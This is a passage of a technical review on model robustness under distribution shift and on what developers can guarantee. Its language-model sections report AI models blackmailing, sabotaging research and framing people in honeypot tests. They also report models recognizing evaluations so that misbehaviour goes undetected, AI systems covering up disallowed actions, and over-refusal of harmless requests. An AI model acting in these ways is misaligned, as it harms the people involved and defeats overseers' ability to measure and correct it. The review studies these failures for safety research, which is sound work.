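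| *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* | Functions | No | Not measured on new functions |

Nobody seems to have tested a preregistered selector of robustness methods on kinds of real shift it was not trained on. Nakai and colleagues came closest to preregistration by deciding beforehand whether a high or low value of each measure counts as good.

Such a test would have to be large. In the experiment by Bell and colleagues, the difference between their rule and always resampling had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across eight datasets. If that is typical, detecting a true average gain of one point with 80% probability would take about 70 independent shifts. ODP-Bench, one of the broadest collections, has 29 datasets but only nine or ten kinds of shift. About ten shifts would be enough to detect a three-point gain, but in the large comparisons even oracle selection beat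 the best single method by less than that. A smaller test could still show whether a selector avoids very bad choices, like the one the nearest-benchmark rule made on MetaShift.

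## Safety training of language models in situations it did not cover

Companies that build language models also have to choose among training methods without knowing what situations the model will encounter. After pretraining, they shape its behavior with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards responses that score well. They can test only a tiny share of these situations, so they have to rely on the training carrying over to the rest. If it doesn't, the model can do far more harm than an image classifier that mislabels a photo, because a model working as an agent can send emails, run programs and delete files.

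Robustness is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. A photograph in the running example shows either a cow or a camel, but a request can have many acceptable responses, and people disagree about which ones are acceptable. Requests also vary too widely for anyone to list the groups on which worst-case performance should be measured. Many failures are errors of conduct rather than knowledge. For example, a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong may still write a threatening email. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use.

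### A capable agent with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the conduct problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. Outside the training distribution, a model keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

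*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder case in a language model. The prompt contained examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When a new expression had no unknowns, the model still asked a pointless question before answering.

The coin is always at the right end of the level during training, a spurious correlation with no exceptions, so the reward doesn't distinguish getting the coin from going right. Placing the coin at random in some training levels reduces the problem, but researchers can do this only because they know which correlation to break. Developers of a language model may not know which correlations they need to break.

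### Training on similar dilemmas and on advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it offers the model a tempting way to misbehave. The main score was the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

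The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar honeypots, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated responses with added instructions in the prompt, such as to be transparent and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The model still resisted in every example, but the responses now contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them worked much better.

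In another dataset, the user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has nothing of its own at stake. Claude revised each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table gives the results, with the amount of data in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
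|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model resists and reasons about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice data left misbehaviour at 19% when the responses had not gone through the final revision. The type of situation in the training data therefore explains only part of the result. Two datasets with the same kind of dilemma can produce results that differ almost as much as those of two training methods, and a descriptor that records only a dataset's topic and size would not capture this difference.

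The test furthest from the training data was a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of both models trained on honeypots. Training directly on honeypots lowered misbehaviour in the honeypot test but not in held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included honeypots, showed a similar pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the honeypot test, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two released models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

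The honeypot score alone could not have shown which method was better, because models trained on the larger honeypot dataset and on the advice data both scored about 1%. But the score is stronger evidence for the advice data, because the honeypots are fairly different from the conversations that model was trained on. Similarly, 90% accuracy on photographs from Kenya is stronger evidence of robustness if the classifier has never trained on photographs from Kenya.

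### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure occurred because Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in agentic situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, including those in science fiction. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

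They therefore tried to change those expectations directly, by training on synthetic documents before the usual fine-tuning. Some documents discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts or academic papers, and others were stories about AIs behaving well. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. Training on a large mixture of both kinds lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% is not comparable with the 1% for advice, because it comes from a different starting model and only one of the three honeypots.

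Among models trained on such documents, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often in the blackmail test. A test of knowledge close to the training data thus predicted behavior in a situation far from it. However, the models differed mainly in the number and mix of documents they had seen, and more documents lowered the blackmail rate. The pattern resembles accuracy on the line, where models trained on more data moved along a line, but this did not establish that every other method would fall on it.

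The researchers also checked whether later training would undo the gains. They ran RL for harmlessness on versions of a smaller Claude model that had first been trained on different documents and fine-tuning data, and the versions that started out better stayed ahead. Separately, they added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to RL conversations. The model never needed the tools, yet its honeypot scores improved faster. The effect was small but significant, and suggests that varying the format of training data can help even when the requests stay the same.

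Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in December 2026, was less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic had applied the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so those techniques evidently did not remove the risk of serious failures. This is compatible with the experiments, which show that some training data carries over much better than other data but do not show that the best data carries over everywhere.

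### A reward model that does not need the picture

RL can also teach the wrong behavior when the reward model that scores responses relies on a shortcut. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models for questions about images, one on each of three preference datasets, and tested each model on all three.

The models chose the preferred answer in 91.4% of cases on average when tested on data from their own training dataset, and in 68.1% when tested on data from another. The researchers then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on the models' own datasets fell by only 1.2 points, so the text alone was nearly always enough to identify the preferred answer. In one dataset, POVID, the creators had made bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, so irrelevant description became a sign of a bad answer. A model trained on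 POVID was right in 100% of POVID test cases but only 47.8% of those from one of the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

To weaken this shortcut, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a second reward model without images alongside the main one. Each training example then gets the weight

L_text / (L_text + L_full)

where L_text is the loss of the model without images and L_full that of the main model. If the losses are 1.6 and 0.4, the weight is 0.8. If the text gives the answer away and the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.2. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that require looking at the picture.

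| Training | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Weighted against the text shortcut | 90.2% | 78.5% |

Ordinary validation would have picked standard training, gaining 1.2 points but losing 10.4 points on the other datasets. The choice also affected the answers users would see. When a reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each question in the MM-Vet benchmark, the standard model trained on the RLHF-V dataset lowered the score from 43.4 without a reward model to 39.9, while the weighted version raised it to 44.5.

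Here a developer could have predicted the problem without any data from another distribution. If a model can judge answers about an image without seeing the image, the training data contains a shortcut. But this check depends on knowing that the answer should require the image. A reward model for plain text might rely on flattery or a confident tone, and it has no separate input that a developer could remove to test for this. Correcting for answer length, the most familiar shortcut, may not be enough either. The models without images remained highly accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

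### When the model recognizes the test

If a language model can distinguish tests from real use, its good behaviour may be linked to whether an input looks like a test. This attribute is common in evaluation and rare in deployment, so developers mostly measure behaviour when it is present but need to know how the model behaves without it.

A model that recognizes tests can score better than one that misbehaves less in real use. Suppose model A recognizes 95% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 8% of other tempting situations. Its measured rate is 0.05 × 8% = 0.4%. Model B misbehaves in 2% of tempting situations, whether or not they are tests. A scores better on the test, although it misbehaves four times as often as B in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

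*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a direction in the network's internal activity that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The intervention removed only part of that awareness, so the rate in real use could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower, since changing a network's internal activity may disturb its behaviour in other ways.

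Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on honeypots. A commenter on the LessWrong post *broadening the training set for alignment* blamed this kind of training for Sonnet 4.5's greater awareness of tests. That explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, training on data close to a test carries a second risk, because the training could improve the score by teaching the model what tests look like. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Advice data seems less likely to teach a model to recognize honeypots, since the assistant in those conversations has no opportunity to misbehave as an agent.

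### How well near scores predict audits

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, provide a much larger comparison. They had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents trained small open models and tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

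(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.25, and a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks gets zero. A separate check disqualified methods that significantly reduced general abilities.

For two failures, the researchers took methods from different points in the ranking and ran 100 audits on each method. In each audit, another AI invents new situations over several turns of conversation. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

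| | Untrained model | Bottom 1% of methods | 10th percentile | Middle | Top method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For both deception and prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, benchmark scores separated poor methods from decent ones but did little to identify the best of the decent ones. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether the benefit of a higher benchmark score really levels off above the middle of the ranking. Still, the method with the highest benchmark score was at most 0.3 points worse on deception than the best method, which is within the margin of error.

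These near tests worked fairly well because the agents had to improve several different benchmarks at once. When teams of agents optimized a single jailbreak benchmark, the winning methods did not carry over to the others. In one case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the floor of 58%. The researchers write that the strength of the generalization is "hard to foresee before running the experiment".

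Refusing too much, the language-model version of predicting one class for everything, can put a method at the top of a ranking that measures only safety. In a run that optimized ten safety measures together on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but refused noticeably more harmless requests. The best submission without that increase reached 21.6.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner use the benchmarks to shortlist methods, an additional benchmark that the agents never saw to choose among the leaders, and the audits to test the final choices. Leaving the audits until last is sensible, because an audit that developers use repeatedly to choose methods gradually becomes another near test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost all audits.

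### Whether anyone predicted the rankings

Kutasov and colleagues did not know at the start which interventions would carry over, and they describe several of the results as surprising. But after the advice data worked, they guessed that it had taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, and they expected documents about the constitution to help for similar reasons. The documents did help, but predicting that one method will work is easier than ranking several.

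Chen, Wen and Kirchner came closer to testing whether experts can predict what will work. They asked 28 researchers, all of whom had published on at least one of the failures, to propose methods without trying them out. The 30 proposals covered seven failures. For three of the seven, no proposal both improved every benchmark and passed the check on general abilities. The best method from the AI agents beat the best human proposal on all seven. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, so the comparison shows that trying many methods and measuring them worked better than expert judgement in advance.

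Prediction is difficult partly because the result depends on what a model learned before safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended values, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents were about different specifications. A selector that used only the fine-tuning data would have to make the same prediction for both models.

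A method can also work well on one model and much less well on another. The OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, used their own data to reproduce the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The effects were much weaker on other models, possibly because the synthetic data was not good enough for those models or because newer models had less room to improve. Under either explanation, the results depend on the model, so a developer would probably need to repeat the comparison on its own model before relying on a published ranking.

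## What can be guaranteed about behaviour after a shift?

A developer who repeats such comparisons on its own model learns how the model behaves in the situations it tested. A guarantee is meant to cover situations that nobody tested. It has the form

error_Q(f) ≤ b for every distribution Q in U

where f is the trained model, b is the promised limit and U is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions for which the promise holds. The mathematics connects b to U. Whether the next deployment belongs to U is a factual question that no proof settles, and it is usually the weaker part of the argument.

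### Two simple guarantees

Suppose a model has error e_g on group g, and a new deployment contains the groups in proportions q_g. If the photographs within each group look the same as before, then

deployment error = Σ_g q_g · e_g ≤ max_g e_g

because the proportions add up to 1. This is the bound that worst-group accuracy provides, and U contains every mix of the same groups. On a new group, such as cows on snow, the model could be wrong every time. If it is wrong on 20% of each known group and 10% of photographs come from new ones, the limit rises from 20% to 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%.

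Someone also has to measure the group errors. With only six held-out images of cows on sand, a model that classifies all six correctly could still have an error rate as high as 39% on that group, at 95% confidence. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% would take 59 such images, all classified correctly.

The second guarantee uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event. For an error ℓ between 0 and 1,

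E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = Σ_z ℓ(z) · (Q(z) − P(z)) ≤ Σ_{z: Q(z) > P(z)} (Q(z) − P(z)) = d

where z is an input together with its label. The inequality drops the negative terms and replaces ℓ with its maximum of 1. A model with 2% error therefore has at most 7% after a shift with d = 0.05. The worst case occurs when all the probability that moves goes from examples the model gets right to examples it gets wrong.

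The shift from the cow and camel training data to the balanced test set has d = 0.40. The table compares the two limits for the background rule and for a model with 80% accuracy in every group.

| Model | Training error | Worst-group limit | Total variation limit | Error on the balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 10% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Right 80% of the time in every group | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

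Each limit is exact for one model and far too pessimistic for the other, so it is worth computing both.

Training data alone cannot determine d, because d also depends on a second distribution. The differences among five training hospitals may not match how a sixth differs from them, and unlabelled inputs from the sixth would not reveal a change in P(Y|X). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that even the distance between input distributions cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples if the distributions are arbitrary. For example, two sets of photographs from the same camera share no identical images, so a direct comparison would put them at the maximum distance of 1.

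### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and colleagues replaced total variation with a distance that depends on the family H of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear classifiers. Their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the errors of classifier h in training (the source) and in deployment (the target). The middle term compares how often two classifiers in H disagree with each other in the two settings, and takes the largest difference over all pairs. Estimating it requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single classifier in H achieves.

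To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d_HΔH higher than in training. In training, it is at most the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

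λ can't be computed without deployment labels, because it includes an error in deployment. Suppose a classifier uses only the background, all the cows in training are on grass and all the camels on sand, and the two animals are equally common. In deployment the backgrounds are swapped. The classifier's inputs are still half grass and half sand, so the middle term is zero. The training error is also zero, but the deployment error is 100%. The bound still holds, because the training and deployment errors of any rule based on the background sum to 1, so λ = 1. A developer who assumed that λ was small would have concluded that the classifier was safe.

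Methods such as DANN reduce the middle term, the distance between the domains, by training features that look alike in both, but this can raise λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the lowest joint error was much higher with DANN's features than with those of a pretrained ResNet-50. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the distance may not be enough when no classifier does well in both domains.

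Estimating the middle term from samples adds a correction to the bound:

4 · √( (2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, v measures the complexity of H, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For linear classifiers on 100 features, v = 101. With 10,000 examples per domain and 95% confidence, the correction is about 1.8, which is more than the maximum possible error. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than five million examples per domain. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why adaptation fails than for certifying a particular model.

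Any guarantee about behaviour after a shift needs assumptions, whatever the algorithm. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies three: the inputs are similar in both domains, some classifier in H does well in both, and P(Y|X) stays the same (covariate shift). It proves that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success for any algorithm that has no deployment labels. For example, suppose the training data are photographs of cows and camels and the deployment data are line drawings. One classifier could use the shape of the head and another the texture of the coat. Both could be perfect on the photographs and disagree on the drawings, and the training labels would give no basis for choosing between them.

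They also proved that reweighting training data to resemble the deployment inputs can greatly improve the result on one task and greatly worsen it on another, even when the data available for training look the same in both. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones. These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee based only on labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, but they do not show that adaptation usually fails.

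### Choosing the radius in distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes a model's highest average loss over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. If the deployment distribution is in that set, the model's average loss there cannot exceed this maximum. For GroupDRO, the maximum is the model's average loss on its worst group.

Another common choice is the set of all distributions within a Wasserstein distance r of the training sample. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Darkening every photograph slightly can produce a total variation distance of 1 but only a small Wasserstein distance, so Wasserstein sets suit gradual changes in the inputs.

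The developer must choose the radius r. The deployment distribution may fall outside the set if r is too small, but a large r means training the model for shifts that never happen. The training sample also differs from the distribution it came from, and in high dimensions this gap shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With ten-dimensional data, halving the gap takes roughly 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many examples. Even a radius just large enough to cover the sampling gap could therefore make training very cautious.

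Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss in deployment, meaning the loss above the lowest achievable there. They avoid the slow rate by bounding errors in average losses instead of the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from. They compare DRO with robust satisficing, which does not use a fixed set of distributions. The user accepts an extra training loss of ε, and the method finds the solution whose loss above that level rises most slowly with distance from the training data. The guarantee covers every distribution but weakens as that distance grows.

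Let D be the Wasserstein distance between training and deployment, and L the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The bounds differ mainly in two terms:

| Method | Term that depends on the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | L · D | None |
| DRO | L · (distance from the deployment to the set) | Largest extra loss within radius r |
| Robust satisficing | k · D, where k ≤ L | ε |

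Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision x between 0 and 1 and a loss of |1 − x·z|. Every training example has z = 1, so standard training and DRO with r = 0.5 both give x = 1. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 gives x = 0.4. The table shows the loss when z changes in deployment.

| Deployment value of z | Standard training and DRO, actual | DRO, bound | Robust satisficing, actual | Robust satisficing, bound |
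|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The DRO bound here is never lower than the bound for standard training, which is the distance |z − 1|. Increasing the radius r lowers the first term by at most L per unit, so DRO improves the bound only if the largest extra loss within the radius grows more slowly than that. In this example, the extra loss grows as fast as the first term falls.

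DRO has the better bound if the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because r can be set to that size. Robust satisficing can have the better bound if the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. For instance, when k is half of L, robust satisficing has the smaller shift term if the assumed size is at most half the true size. In a simulation of ten shops ordering stock before a rise in demand, DRO ordered far too much when the rise was overestimated and stock was cheap, and its total cost was well above that of standard training. With more expensive stock, DRO could do better than robust satisficing.

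These experiments concern inventory, where a planner may well know that demand will rise, but few developers of image classifiers know the Wasserstein distance between their training data and the images from a new hospital. The bounds also assume that the loss changes gradually with the data, which is not true of classification error, because a tiny change to an image can flip a prediction.

### Conformal prediction

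Conformal prediction guarantees something different. Instead of limiting the model's error, it attaches a set of labels to each input and promises that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Hold out n labelled calibration examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the model fits it, such as 1 minus the predicted probability of the correct label.
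3. Take the score in position 0.9(n + 1), counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than that threshold.

If the threshold is 0.6, a photograph that the model rates 70% cow and 30% camel gets the set {cow}. One rated 55% and 45% gets both labels. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model will often produce sets too large to be useful.

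Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Covariate shift violates this requirement. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if easy cases are over-represented in the calibration data, the threshold will be too low. In the clinic where the share of older patients rose from 30% to 60%, if the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 96% of young patients and 76% of older ones, coverage falls from 90% to 84%.

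Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the promise by weighting the calibration scores. The weight of an input x is how much more likely it is in deployment than in training, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). In the clinic, this is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for older patients and 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 for young ones. When the method sets the threshold for a new input x, calibration example i counts for

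w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

of the total, and the new input's own share counts as an infinitely bad score. If the weights are correct and P(Y|X) has not changed, coverage is at least 90% on average.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this weighting on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, repeating the experiment 5,000 times. After an artificial shift, intervals designed for 90% coverage averaged 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights. Weights estimated from unlabelled deployment inputs gave 91.0%. Weighting also made coverage vary more between repetitions, because it reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the clinic, 1,000 weighted calibration patients have an effective sample size of about 700.

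These conditions were favourable because there were only five input variables and one of the estimators, logistic regression, could represent the shift exactly. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, tested a harder case, predicting properties of molecules unlike those in the calibration data. The table gives the average gap between target and actual coverage, in percentage points. Kernel mean matching (KMM) assigns bounded weights to the calibration inputs to make them resemble the new ones. Its selective version first discards the half of the new molecules that are least well represented in the calibration data.

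| Dataset | No weights | Logistic regression weights | KMM | Selective KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV dataset, coverage was worse with the logistic regression weights than with no weights. Selective KMM performed best throughout, but it gives no guarantee for the molecules it discards, and on BBB-Martins its coverage of the molecules it kept was still 21 points off target.

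Wrong weights ŵ reduce coverage by at most ½ E_P|ŵ − w|, a known result that Pournaderi (2026) attributes to Lei and Candès in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. This limit is the total variation distance between the assumed and actual patient mix. If the clinic assumed 45% older patients when the true share was 60%, the limit would be 15 percentage points, so coverage could fall from 90% to 75%. With weighting, the guarantee therefore depends on how far the deployment is from the developer's estimate of it, rather than from the training data. That distance should be easier to assess if unlabelled inputs are available. Weighting gives no protection if the disease rate among older patients changes.

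The guaranteed coverage is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. Pournaderi notes that even without a shift, about half of large calibration samples produce a threshold with less than the guaranteed coverage. A stricter guarantee limits the risk for the one threshold in use. If no weight exceeds 4, certifying 95% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 9,600 calibration examples under a simple bound and 1,100 under a sharper one. With fewer examples, the certified set would have to contain every label.

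Neither version protects small groups. In Pournaderi's running example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of the deployment data. A calibration set of 1,000 would contain no one from this subgroup about 61% of the time. Overall coverage can be 95% even if the prediction sets miss the correct label for every member of the subgroup.

### Testing a deployed model's error

After deployment, a developer can check whether the model's error has risen instead of promising that it won't. A natural test is whether the error in use exceeds the error before deployment by more than a set tolerance, since many shifts are harmless.

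Repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) avoids this with confidence sequences, which are ranges computed over time that have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of all containing the true error. The developer can therefore check the results after every case without increasing the false-alarm rate.

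This guarantee limits false alarms, not missed or late ones. Some tests, including the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), track the average error since deployment began, so a long period of low error can delay the alarm. Suppose a model has 2% error on its first 1,000 cases and 12% after that, and the alarm threshold is 5%. The average crosses the threshold only after another 429 cases, about 51 of them wrong. The alarm would come later still, because the test must also rule out chance. Testing recent cases separately would be faster but would give each test less data.

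Late labels add to the delay. If a clinic sees 100 patients a day and learns their outcomes after 90 days, the model will have made 9,000 predictions before the first label from after the shift arrives. If the shift raised its error rate by ten percentage points, about 900 of those predictions would be additional mistakes. Missing labels can also hide the problem. If only patients whom the model flags get a biopsy, the cancers it misses go unlabelled.

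*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes an alarm that uses only the inputs. Not every change in P(Y|X) can be detected from the inputs, so the alarm depends on an assumption about how they relate to the model's errors. It can give an early warning, but a developer still needs some labels to check it.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* separates tests for a shift in the data from tests for a loss of performance. When a loss is detected, the paper recommends searching for the affected patients. Finding them remains an open problem, and monitoring many subgroups at once requires a further correction for false alarms. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

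### Restricting where the model operates

A developer can also make the ambiguity set smaller by limiting where the model is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes how safety engineers do this. They define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work, and derive safety requirements for each component. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that the system meets those requirements. Nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the domain.

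Staying inside a detector's domain does not ensure good performance, so the safety case needs evidence about gaps within the domain. The review's example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars, whose domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones. The detector may never have learned a rare European sign because the training set contained too few examples. Training can also fail on a sign despite adequate data.

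OOD detectors watch for inputs of these kinds while the system runs, and a fallback takes over when they find one. The car might stop, or a radiologist might read the scan. Suppose 10% of inputs are from outside the domain, the detector misses 20% of those, and the model is wrong on all the inputs it misses. With 2% error inside the domain, the model's mistakes affect at most

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

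of all inputs. But engineers can measure the miss rate only on unusual inputs they already have. If the detector misses 90% of a new kind, the limit rises to 10.8%. A cow on sand might not trigger it at all, since both the animal and the background are familiar.

If the detector also flags 5% of ordinary inputs, 1,250 of every 10,000 inputs go to the fallback, 450 of them unnecessarily. A hospital without enough radiologists to read them would have to raise the detection threshold, so the detector would miss more shifted inputs. Test-time adaptation creates a separate problem for the safety case, because an adapted model is no longer the one the testers examined.

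### Proof or monitoring

The case for basing assurance on proof rests partly on the weaknesses of monitoring and testing. A monitor finds a harmful shift only after the model has made mistakes, which is too late if one mistake can kill someone. Testing is a poor way to establish that failures are very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in a million fails takes about three million cases without a failure, and the result applies only to the distribution they came from. A proof covers every case in its set, including those nobody has seen, and its assumptions can be inspected.

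The argument for evidence and monitoring is that someone has to choose the set of shifts a guarantee covers, and the actual shift may fall outside it. The review of autonomous systems points out that developers may not fully know the deployment environment at design time, and that systems and their surroundings change. The paper on digital health notes that covariate-shift tests assume a stable P(Y|X), which is typically impossible to verify without explicit testing. A correct proof based on that assumption could therefore fail to apply to the hospital. Monitoring can reveal that an assumption has failed if labels are available.

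The usefulness of a proof depends largely on whether software can check that the system is still inside the set the proof covers. For a robot arm, a proof that it stops in time below a certain speed is a better basis than monitoring, because a controller can measure and limit the speed. A proof for all distributions within a total variation distance of 0.05 is harder to use, and monitoring is indispensable, because nobody can tell from a single input whether the distribution has moved by 0.04 or 0.4. Safety cases already combine formal tests, where possible, with monitoring after deployment. Nobody can list all the situations a language-model agent might face, and the agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Proofs are therefore more realistic for the limits around the agent, such as which files it can change, than for its behaviour.

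### What a developer can truthfully claim

A measurement of the finished model is valid even if the developer was unsure which method to choose. With 1,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured error, provided the developer settled on the model before testing it on those examples. If the developer tested 20 models on the same examples and kept the best, the margin is 5.5 points. These margins apply whether the method was chosen by a trained selector, from a causal graph or by guessing.

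The developer loses any guarantee that depends on diagnosing the shift correctly. For example, weighted conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only if the shift is covariate shift and the weights are accurate. If the developer chose that method because covariate shift seemed likely, the guarantee is only as reliable as that judgement.

Suppose a company sells a model that reads chest scans and has tested it at five hospitals. It could state with 95% confidence that the error is at most 2% on scans like those from the five hospitals combined. It could add that the error is at most 7% wherever the total variation distance from those scans is at most 0.05, if it admits it does not know which hospitals meet this condition. It could also state the monitor's false-alarm rate, the 90-day wait for outcomes, and which scanners the model does not support. Without further evidence, it could not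 claim that the model is robust to distribution shift, or that its chosen method will do better than standard training at the next hospital.
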